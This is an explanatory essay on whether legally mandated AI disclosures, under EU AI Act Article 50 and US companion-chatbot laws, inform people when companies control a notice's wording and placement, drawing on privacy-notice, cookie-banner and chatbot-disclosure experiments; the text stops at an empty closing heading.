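# Do mandated AI disclosures inform people when companies control the wording, placement and tone?

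## What AI disclosure laws require and what they leave to companies

AI disclosure laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or when something they are reading, hearing or watching came from one. In the European Union, this requirement is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. In the United States, twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are built for continuing, personal or emotional conversation. These laws specify what people must be told but mostly let companies decide how the notice says it.

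An insurer with a chatbot on its website could open the chat with "You are interacting with an AI system." It could show a photograph of a smiling woman and the greeting "Hi, I'm Mia, your AI assistant! I'm here day and night to find the cover that suits you." Or it could write "Welcome. What can we help you with?" and put "AI-powered chat" in small grey type under the message box.

A lawyer could defend any of these as disclosure, since each contains the fact that the customer is talking to an AI. They differ in framing, which means everything about a notice that can vary while the required fact stays the same, including its wording, placement, timing, tone and surroundings. The plain sentence appears alone at the top of the window. The Mia greeting puts the letters "AI" between a woman's first name and a sales pitch, next to a face. Only customers who look below the text box see the grey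 line. Experiments can test how much these differences change what people take in, but the law determines which greetings the insurer may use, and the most detailed law on this point is the European one.

### Who owes which notice under Article 50

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page divides four duties between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own service. The table omits the exception that applies to all four duties, which covers systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

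| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI nature of the interaction is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read | Help with standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
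| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits is operating on them | None |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work; no duty for text with human review and an editor who takes responsibility |

The provider is responsible for the chatbot notice, but it can take some work to find out who the provider is. If the insurer had its chatbot built and runs it under its own brand, the insurer is the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give an in-house chatbot of this sort as an example. If the insurer instead licenses a finished product and runs it under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider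 and the insurer owes no notice under 50(1). The insurer still designs the web page around the chat window. The Commission wants providers to make sure that people stay informed for as long as a system is in use, whoever deploys it, but it attaches this duty to the system as the provider put it on the market. A company that does not owe the notice can therefore control part of its framing.

Paragraph 5 contains the only general rule on how a notice must look. People must receive the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter its output, and the notice must meet any accessibility rules that already apply to the product.

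A provider can skip the chatbot notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI. The phrase comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. To use the exception, the provider must work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target audience, and judge how alert an average member of that group would be. The provider also bears the burden of proof. The Commission reads the exception narrowly, for cases where almost no doubt remains. It notes that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they meet it. It rules out the exception where the general public can reach the system and that public includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled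 character in a single-player game, but a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform does not. On this reading, nearly every consumer chatbot needs a notice, seemingly including those famous for being AI.

### What the Commission expects of a chatbot notice

The Commission takes the purpose of the chatbot notice from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The notice should help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, keep them from relying on it too much, and let them calibrate their trust. Calibrated trust means relying on a system more when it is right than when it is wrong. A customer who starts to doubt everything the insurer's chatbot writes, including the correct premium, trusts it less but is no better calibrated.

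The Commission also names simpler aims for Article 50 as a whole, including reducing impersonation, deception and fraud. If the aim is to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, a notice succeeds once the customer knows that Mia is software. Calibrated trust also requires the customer to have some idea of when the software goes wrong, which the required disclosure does not cover.

The required content is deliberately minimal. Under Article 50(1), providers need only tell people explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial and not human. This is an identity notice. A purpose notice would also say what the company has set the system up to achieve, and for whom. For the insurer's chatbot, Mia, it might say that Mia recommends only the insurer's own policies and that the company judges it by sales. Article 50(1) does not require this. The Commission goes further for AI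 agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating for someone. An agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting as well as that it is artificial, because the people it deals with need to know who has delegated authority to it and who answers for the consequences. This covers whom the system serves, but not what it is set up to achieve. No one has to tell the insurer's customers on whose behalf Mia is acting.

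On form, the Commission leaves providers free to choose any appropriate technique, provided that the notice is clear, distinguishable and on time, and that it takes account of children, elderly people and people with disabilities where the system is likely to meet them. Its examples of suitable techniques include:

- a plain-language banner or a first message in the chat, if need be with a badge that stays on screen;
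- a spoken statement at the start of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant";
- icons, coloured frames or a recognisable "AI" symbol that back up the text.

The document recommends placing the notice near the input field and using standardised labels where they exist. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission is firmer about which disclosures are not enough on their own. A provider cannot rely solely on a sentence in the terms and conditions, a web address, the documentation, or a watermark that only software can detect. Ambiguous signals, such as the bare word "assistant" or human-like representations that may mislead, are also insufficient. So is a blanket statement such as "Services on this website use AI", because it does not tell people which part of the site they are dealing with. The Commission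 also rejects technical descriptions like "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind current chatbots) because they do not explain "the function or implications of the system for the user and its artificial origin". Taken literally, this would require providers to disclose more than the fact that the system is AI. That is a little inconsistent with the Commission's own model sentence, "You are interacting with an AI system", which explains neither function nor implications.

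The insurer's plain sentence is safe because it matches the Commission's wording exactly. Mia's greeting is harder to judge. "Assistant" alone would fail, but the Commission recommends "AI-powered assistant", so the greeting's compliance depends on the word "AI". The photograph and first name look like the human-like representation the Commission warns against, but that warning concerns signals "when used alone", and here they appear with the word "AI". The provider would argue that the text corrects any false impression the picture gives. An inspector might reply that the Commission also wants notices to avoid "any risks of deception or manipulation". The grey line is close to the input field, where the Commission recommends putting a notice, but it may be too faint to see.

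Such a case depends on what "clear and distinguishable" means in practice. The Commission explains "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" as easy to identify as separate from the surroundings. A notice fails if people can easily overlook it under normal conditions. Because these criteria concern what people see and understand, somebody could in principle measure whether a notice meets them. But the Commission doesn't set a share of users who must notice or understand a chatbot notice, describe how to measure that share, or require providers to test their notices on users. Two inspectors could therefore apply the guidelines faithfully to the same notice and disagree about whether it complies.

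### A code of practice for labels but not for chatbots

Companies have more guidance on other parts of Article 50. In June 2026 the Commission published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, drafted by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss, in its summary of the code and the guidelines, reports around 190 signatories by the end of July. The code covers the machine-readable marks of 50(2), the labels on deepfakes and public-interest text under 50(4), and the "clear and distinguishable" rule as it applies to those marks and labels. Companies that sign and follow the code have a predictable way to demonstrate compliance. Non-signatories have to show that their own measures are adequate, typically by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more questions.

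The code does not cover chatbot notices. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies "can determine adequate compliance measures themselves" for these notices, while taking the guidelines into account. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, Article 50(7) would have let it impose common rules for the marks and labels, but not for chatbot notices.

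The code is much more precise about marks that machines read than about disclosures that people read. For machine-readable marks, it calls for at least two marking techniques for most kinds of output, no watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), and a free detection tool, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for bulk requests. Even the deepfake label, for which the Commission has designed official icons, need only be recognisable at once and stay visible for "a sufficient duration", as Paul, Weiss describe it. Engineers can check whether a watermark survives compression, but nobody has written down a corresponding check for the wording of a disclosure.

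Other EU laws limit companies' discretion a little. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and the Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to describe those characteristics before a customer signs up. The Commission notes that AI may be a main characteristic of a subscription chatbot or companion app, in which case the seller has to disclose it before the contract, whether or not the AI is obvious. These rules prohibit misleading notices but do little about accurate ones that are easy to miss.

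### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

The American laws cover a narrower set of products but often demand more of them. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the statutes. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most apply only to chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship over many conversations, but five, including Colorado's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function. Eleven of the twelve laws would therefore probably not cover the insurer's Mia, which clearly falls under Article 50.

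All twelve require providers to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that the user is communicating with an AI system. This standard leaves companies as much discretion as Europe's "clear and distinguishable" requirement. Some states require the notice at the start, while others require it to be repeated or kept on screen during long conversations. Several are stricter when the user is a minor. Washington goes furthest on content by requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human to any user. Several other states have that rule only for minors.

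California's Senate Bill 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were talking to a human. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors. This "reasonable person" test resembles the European exception for obvious AI, but European providers must give notice unless they can show that the AI is obvious. In California, the default is no notice to adults, and the operator is the first to judge whether its chatbot would mislead a reasonable person.

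Under both tests, a company's design choices help determine whether it owes a notice at all. The Commission treats a human profile picture, a natural-sounding voice and personalised conversation as making an AI less obvious, and the same features would make a reasonable person in California easier to mislead.

Disclosure is one of several duties in these laws. All twelve require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, ten add protections for minors, and several forbid a chatbot to pose as a mental health professional. Connecticut also bars companies from offering children a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, whatever notice the company gives. Regulators may still add detail, and Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026.

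### Enforcement up to December 2026

In the EU, enforcement began the day the duties took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems integrated into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU regulates separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and national authorities supervise the rest. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, and the AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it oversees. National authorities therefore supervise most company chatbots, and the Commission cautions that enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

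A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, and EU institutions face at most €750,000. By early December 2026, four months after Article 50 took effect, there appeared to be no public fine or named case under it. That is early for a new regime, but it means companies are still writing chatbot notices without any decisions to show them what complies.

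The prominent American cases rest on other laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the suits are separate but coordinated, and their core allegation is that the company broke laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing its products as safe while it rushed its safety testing. The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The dispute is mainly about what the company told people about safety, not whether users knew that ChatGPT was an AI.

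PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July that attorneys general were policing AI with long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws instead of new AI statutes. These older laws may prove more useful against misleading framing. A deceptive-practices claim concerns whether a company misled people, so a company could in principle lose one even though its notice contained the required words. New York is preparing to enforce both the older laws and new AI rules. Its attorney general, Letitia James, has set up a unit for AI safety, digital scams and privacy. According to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), the unit will enforce new requirements for AI developers from January 2027 and further chatbot protections for children from June.

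### Why cookie banners are the closest precedent

Article 50 is so new that there is little record of how companies use the freedom it gives them, but there is a long record for two older kinds of notice. EU rules on electronic privacy require websites to give visitors clear information and get their consent before storing cookies that are not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation, in application since 2018, lists what companies must tell people about the use of their data and requires concise, intelligible and plain language. Like Article 50, both laws specify what to disclose and set a standard of clarity without a numerical threshold, but leave the wording and layout to companies, which have an interest in how people respond. The resulting designs vary so much that researchers have been able to compare them and run experiments with them. The Commission seems aware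 of the parallel, since it asks providers to keep their notices proportionate so that users do not stop seeing them, an effect it calls "banner blindness".

AI notices differ from cookie banners in what they ask of people and in the incentives behind them. A cookie banner asks for a decision, and the most common measure of its effect is the consent rate, the share of visitors who accept, though visitors can accept without understanding the banner. An AI notice usually asks for no decision, so it has no consent rate, and its effect, if any, is on what the reader understands. A website that earns money from tracking wants visitors to accept, but companies can benefit from either hiding or publicizing their use of AI. One insurer may make its notice hard to find because it worries that customers will hang up on a machine, while a competitor advertises the same technology.

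## How to tell whether a notice has informed someone

An AI notice can improve a customer's decision only if the company displays it and the customer notices, reads, understands, believes and uses it. On the insurer's website, using it might mean checking Mia's answer about flood damage against the policy document before buying. Fewer customers remain after each step, as the table illustrates with invented figures for 1,000 customers who open the chat.

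| Step | Share who get past it | Customers left |
|---|---|---|
| The page displays the notice on the customer's screen | 95% | 950 |
| The customer notices it | 70% | 665 |
| Reads it | 80% | 532 |
| Understands it | 85% | 452 |
| Believes it | 90% | 407 |
| Uses it | 50% | 203 |

Only about a fifth of the customers end up using the notice, although none of these rates looks alarming on its own. Because the rates multiply, even a notice that kept 90% of people at every step would keep only 53% of them through all six. Improving the weakest steps helps most. If the insurer made the notice easier to spot and raised the second rate from 70% to 90%, 262 customers would use it instead of 203. Convincing all the doubters at the fifth step would raise the number only from 203 to 226.

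Framing can make a notice fail at different steps. Small grey type stops people at the second step, while a photograph of a smiling woman beside the letters "AI" may confuse or reassure people who have read every word. A low rate of use, the last step, doesn't prove that the notice failed, because a customer may learn that Mia is software, think it over and still buy the same policy.

### How much people read

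Researchers have often measured reading, mostly with privacy policies and terms of service. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated how long Americans would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the average user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year. That comes to 244 hours a year per person, or 40 minutes a day. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not fit its own calculation. Skimming saved some time, but volunteers who only had to find the company's street address in a policy still took around six minutes.

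Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 people sign up for a fictitious social network. When offered a quick-join option, 74% used it to skip the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, and 93% accepted them. However, 98% of participants missed clauses that would let the company share their data with the US National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

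People may be careless with a fictitious network because nothing is at stake, but few read the terms on real sites either. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites work by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who found that roughly one person in a thousand opened the standard terms online before agreeing to them, and that those who did stayed for a median of 29 seconds. Privacy policies also grew by around 25% worldwide after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, even though it asks for brevity, according to a longitudinal analysis cited in *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024).

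Most of this evidence is about long texts, but an AI notice can be very short. The Commission's model sentence, "You are interacting with an AI system", has seven words. At 250 words a minute, someone who met it on all 1,462 sites would spend 41 minutes a year reading AI notices, compared with 244 hours for the privacy policies. Reading time therefore can't explain why a customer misses one. But the habit of ignoring notices might carry over, since people could easily have picked it up from the long ones and now apply it to everything that looks similar.

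People can also misunderstand a notice that is short and easy to read. *Secrets and Likes* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2020) reports a survey of people who had used their browser's "private browsing" mode, two thirds of whom overestimated how much it protected them.

### The gain from a notice

The most direct way to find out whether a notice informed people is to ask them about the fact it contains. A researcher assigns visitors at random to see the page with the notice or without it, then asks both groups the same question. The gain from the notice is the difference between them:

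gain = share who answer correctly with the notice − share who answer correctly without it

Suppose that 78% of the customers who saw the insurer's notice know that Mia is software, and 70% of those who saw no notice know it too. (These figures are also invented.) The notice then accounts for a gain of only 8 percentage points. Where nearly everybody already knows, even a perfect notice can produce only a small gain, so it helps to report the starting level alongside the gain.

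Guessing makes the measured gain in knowledge smaller than the real gain. On a question with two possible answers, half of the people who don't know will guess correctly, so a notice that taught the fact to 16% of customers would raise the share of correct answers by 8 points. Asking for more than a yes or no reduces the problem.

The gain also depends heavily on the question. Comprehension means being able to state correctly what a notice says and what follows from it, and a person may manage the first but not the second. Most customers may correctly answer whether Mia is a person, but far fewer may correctly answer whether Mia would ever recommend another company's policy. A notice that only identifies Mia as AI doesn't help them with the second question. American lending law shows how wide this gap can get. Since 1968 lenders have had to disclose a loan's annual percentage rate, or APR,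 and borrowers have become more aware of it. But in one leading study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, people who knew more about the APR knew less about the finance charge, which is the loan's cost to them in dollars.

Even a large gain in knowledge can leave most people poorly informed. In a 2002 study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider also discuss, Hall and colleagues tried to teach patients how their health plans' payments to doctors could create conflicts of interest. They sent the information by post, followed up by phone, and reinforced it with repetition and quiz questions. Patients' knowledge rose greatly, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions.

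Researchers and companies sometimes ask instead whether people remember the notice. Recall is easy to measure, but it's a poor substitute for the gain. One customer may remember the grey line "AI-powered chat" but think it means that a human agent uses AI to look things up. Another may have learned from the notice that Mia is software but forgotten the notice itself. Measuring recall would wrongly count the first as informed and the second as uninformed. Recall also has no baseline to subtract, since people who saw no notice have nothing to remember.

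Changes in behaviour can also be misleading evidence that a notice informed someone. Acquisti and colleagues describe an experiment in which making a privacy policy more prominent led people to disclose less about themselves, whether the policy protected their privacy or intruded on it. Participants apparently reacted to the policy's presence rather than its content. In another experiment the researchers describe, shoppers who got clear information about sellers' privacy practices paid roughly 4% more to buy from the more protective ones. This is better evidence that the information reached people, because their choices depended on its content.

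### Trust and calibrated trust

The same test applies to trust, which the Commission wants AI notices to calibrate. Suppose customers follow Mia's advice 80% of the time when it is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The insurer adds a warning, and both rates fall by 20 points, to 60% and 40%. A survey would correctly find that the warning had lowered trust, but customers are no better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the two rates is still 20 points.

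Whether the warning did any good then depends on how often Mia is right. If she is right half the time, customers handle 60 out of 100 pieces of advice properly (following the correct ones and rejecting the wrong ones) with or without the warning. If she is right 90% of the time, they handle 76 properly without the warning and only 60 with it, because making people warier of a mostly reliable system leads them to reject more good advice. A reassuring notice could raise the rates at which customers follow correct and wrong advice by the same amount, and they would be no better at telling the two apart. So a change in trust in either direction doesn't show that a notice informed anyone.

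Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured these rates in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 participants two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the best available, and answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time and looked only at cases where it contradicted the participant's first answer.

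| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Advice that implied the answer without stating it | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Advice followed by a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlighting had about the same effect as the invented warning, and participants followed less of both the correct and the wrong advice. Participants who saw the disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", followed less of the wrong advice but no less of the correct advice. The disclaimer was the only one of the three designs that clearly beat plain advice on the researchers' measure, the first rate divided by the second.

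I would not put much weight on that one success. Each group had only about 100 people, and the disclaimer brought no reliable improvement when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. The ratio is also slightly generous, since it rises from 1.33 to 1.5 in the invented example even though customers have only become more suspicious in general. Newer work gives another reason not to treat falling trust as protection. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it but did not reliably weaken its effect on their judgement.

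### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, think all these losses are built into regulating by disclosure. Lawmakers have to pick a problem that information can solve and specify the right information. Companies have to interpret the rule, gather the facts and present them, often against their own interest. The public has to want the information, find it, understand it and work out what to do with it. They expect success to be rare because so many things have to go right, and they found that it was rare in their survey of the evidence on loans, medical consent and contracts. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the pair's book of the same name, concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

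Two of their arguments apply particularly to AI notices. The first is that people often don't want to make the decisions that disclosure prepares them for. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information about their treatment but 33 on wanting to make the decision themselves. The second is that a useless disclosure can do harm, because it lets lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem and gives companies a defence. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term partly because the company hid it, and that argument is much harder to make once the company has disclosed the term in the approved way. Likewise, an insurer that displays the required sentence may find it easier to answer a customer who complains that Mia misled her.

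Their argument is weaker against a notice that contains one simple fact, because they mainly criticise the disclosures that come with mortgages and surgery, where people need to absorb a lot of unfamiliar information at once. Telling someone that she is talking to a machine is much easier. Getting her to rely on the machine only when it is right is closer to the tasks at which they expect disclosure to fail.

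Bubb's *TMI?* (2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know*, accepts much of their evidence but rejects the presumption against disclosure that they draw from it. Bubb wants regulators to test each rule separately, and restaurant hygiene grades show why. After Los Angeles made restaurants display their grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. Similar schemes in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit, probably because the inspections produced uninformative grades. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score one year did little to predict its scores at later inspections. A short, prominent notice can work if the information in it is true and worth knowing.

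Some short notices change behaviour, apparently without informing anyone. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average customer's order had 6% fewer calories. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not improve significantly, but more of them cited calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. Bubb suggests that the numbers worked partly by reminding customers of calories. That may be enough if the goal is to get people to eat less, but it is not enough for Article 50, which aims at informed decisions. The Starbucks notice would score close to zero on the gain measure.

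Other defenders of disclosure argue that customers don't need to read it, because journalists, regulators and competitors will. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt this, arguing that consumer watchdogs can usually get the information without a mandate and often rely on their own tests. Companies can also give the few careful readers a better deal without improving the terms for everyone else. But McDonald and Cranor describe how, before American companies had any general duty to publish a privacy policy, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue those that broke the policies they had posted, even though almost no customer read them.

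This route hardly depends on framing, since a journalist or an inspector will look for the grey line under the message box. But an identity notice gives them little. A reporter can establish in about a minute that Mia is software, and a rival insurer gains nothing from knowing it. A purpose notice would give them more, because a regulator could check whether Mia really recommends policies in the way the insurer claims. A notice that only identifies the AI has to work through the customers themselves, whom faint type and a friendly face can put off.

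## Where, when and how often the notice appears

An AI notice can influence customers' decisions only if they see it where and when they can still act on it. The best evidence on placement comes from cookie banners. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) ran three field experiments on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019, showing different banners to 82,890 visitors and recording what each visitor clicked.

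### Position on the screen

The website offered product information and reviews. Most visitors arrived from a search engine, and about 85% normally left within ten seconds. More than three quarters used a phone or tablet. The researchers assigned new visitors to the banner versions in turn and used a cookie to keep each visitor on the same version. After a visitor clicked, or after 30 seconds without a click, the banner changed into an invitation to a short survey.

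In the position experiment, 14,135 visitors each saw the same banner in one of six places, with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons that looked alike. When the banner sat in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 9.6% when it ran as a bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% when it ran along the top.

Most websites at the time used the bars. In the researchers' sample of 1,000 banners from popular European sites, 58% ran along the bottom and 27% along the top, while fewer than 4% sat in the bottom-left corner. Because 86% of the banners offered no choice beyond confirming, companies lost little when visitors ignored them and had little reason to look for a better place.

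The corner box probably did better than the top bar because it covered the text that visitors had come to read, whereas the bar mostly hid the site's logo and header. The results by screen size are consistent with this. Only 5.5% of visitors responded on screens of at least 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, where a box hides less of the page, compared with 25.6% on smaller screens. An inspector who checks a notice on a large office monitor may therefore misjudge what customers see on their phones.

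The survey fits this explanation, though only 110 people answered it, about one in 270 of those invited to. Participants could give more than one reason. Of the 61 who had clicked, 44 said the banner distracted them from the website, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 clicked out of habit. Only 11 wanted to protect their privacy. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had never noticed the banner.

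So the click rate is a poor measure of how many people a banner informed. Many visitors clicked to get rid of it, and some who didn't click may have read it. Half of the visitors who clicked a simple banner did so within four or five seconds, which is long enough to read about 20 words. Many survey participants also misunderstood the buttons. When the researchers asked what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site, and 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Only four wrote that they could keep using it.

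An AI notice usually has no button, so people can carry on without responding to it. On the insurer's website, the first message in the chat is most like the corner box, because it sits in the column of text that the customer has to read anyway. The grey line under the message box is more like the top bar, since it covers nothing the customer wants. The Commission recommends both a first-turn greeting and a notice near the input field, but the banner results suggest that the greeting is much more effective.

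The insurer could also cover the whole chat window with the notice until the customer dismisses it. Nearly everyone who went on to chat would then click, though perhaps for the same reasons as the visitors to the German site. Companies tend to dislike this design. Only 7% of the sampled banners blocked the page, and Utz and colleagues could not test a banner in the middle of the screen because the site's owner did not want them to block access.

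### What changed besides position

The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, kept the banner in the bottom-left corner and varied the choices it offered. Some visitors could only close it or confirm. Others could accept or decline everything, tick categories of cookies such as "marketing", or tick individual companies such as Google and Facebook. Each version with a choice also had a variant that steered visitors towards accepting, with a highlighted button or boxes already ticked.

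Between 14% and 55% of visitors responded, depending on the version. This range was higher than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had enlarged the type, which also enlarged the banner, after finding that the text was tiny on some phones. A company can therefore undo much of the benefit of a good position by using small type.

Pre-ticked boxes greatly increased consent. About 30% of phone and tablet users and 10% of desktop users agreed to all tracking when every box was already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. The researchers compared this with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that runs consent banners for about 2,000 websites. Its users accepted everything 99% of the time with ticked boxes and 6% of the time with empty ones. Visitors' views on tracking can hardly have differed that much between the groups, so the consent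 rates mostly reflected the default settings.

The third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, varied whether the banner said the site "uses cookies" or "collects your data", and whether it linked to the privacy policy. Slightly more people made a choice when the banner mentioned cookies, and the link made no significant difference. The wording effect was 0.08 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for position.

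The experiment recorded only clicks, so it does not show that wording affects understanding much less than position does. A visitor who reads "collects your data" may understand far more than one who reads "uses cookies" and still click the same button to get back to the page. Detecting that difference would have required asking visitors questions, and the survey was too small to compare the versions.

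### The moment of disclosure

A customer on the telephone can't overlook a spoken notice, but the company can choose when to give it. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of disclosure and its timing by randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Calls became much shorter, and customers were curt with the chatbot, which they judged less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later reduced the loss in sales.

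Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 customers buy when nobody tells them they are talking to a machine, and about 10 buy when they are told at the start. The company loses 40 sales by disclosing early. Those sales depended on customers not knowing, so they are the clearest sign that the fact mattered to people's decisions. A larger loss of sales therefore means that customers had a greater need for the early notice.

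A company that tested timing by sales alone would therefore keep moving the notice back, ideally to just after the purchase, when it can't lose the company a sale because it can't change the customer's decision. A researcher who phoned customers the next day and asked whether they had spoken to a machine would miss this problem. Everyone who had listened to the end would answer correctly, so the researcher would find a large gain in knowledge. If the researcher asked the same question just before the purchase, there would be no gain.

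One argument for delaying disclosure is that customers who hear the advice before learning it came from a machine can judge it on its merits. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales after disclosure to prejudice against machines, since undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers. The drop is no evidence of calibrated trust, because customers seem to have turned away from disclosed chatbots whatever the quality of the offer. But selling well is different from giving good advice, and callers have few ways to check advice during the conversation. Before the disclosure, they may also tell the machine things about their finances that they would otherwise have kept from it.

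The 2019 chatbots followed a fixed script, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. The loss today may therefore be smaller than 79.7%, so that figure is not a reliable estimate for the insurer's Mia.

Article 50 requires companies to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. According to the European Commission, this means at least once at the start of every session, and again for each new person who uses the system. Launching a conversation with a chatbot counts as a first interaction. A voice assistant has to identify itself when the call begins, so a company in the EU can't lawfully use the late disclosure that reduced the loss in the experiment. The company still has the same reason to reduce the loss, and can do so through the wording, the voice and how quickly the assistant moves on to the next sentence.

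### When the truth comes out afterwards

A company that hides its use of AI also runs a risk. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, measured this risk in December 2024 with 1,500 American adults. Participants read four real social media posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, the posts were made without AI, so any difference between the groups came from what participants learned about the posts' origin.

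One group saw the label "This message was generated by AI", and another saw "This message was edited by AI". A third saw a statement denying any use of AI, and a fourth saw no label. The fifth group also read the posts without a label, but afterwards learned that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had used AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Labelling the posts from the start lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and posts labelled "edited" were rated no more credible than those labelled "generated". Participants who learned about the AI afterwards trusted the CDC half a point less than those who saw a label from the start, and found the agency less transparent. The early label did not clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than no label did, so its main benefit was avoiding the larger loss of trust from late disclosure. Participants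 who saw no label apparently didn't suspect AI.

The label also reduced what people learned about health. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss of information, but this figure seems to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer, because it matches the coefficient in their regression. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall, so a 17% fall in the odds is a small loss of roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. The researchers doubt that the badge merely distracted people, because the badge denying AI use looked the same and did not reduce learning.

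The two experiments explain why companies may prefer to keep quiet when no law stops them. An early notice harms the company a little every time, while hiding the AI does more harm but only if somebody finds out. A company that thinks discovery unlikely will see silence as the better choice, though a fine for breaching Article 50 adds to the harm if it is caught. The comparison is rough because participants in the fifth group learned from the news that the company had deliberately concealed the AI. They might have reacted more mildly if the company had told them itself, even a little late.

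### Why repeating a notice helps less each time

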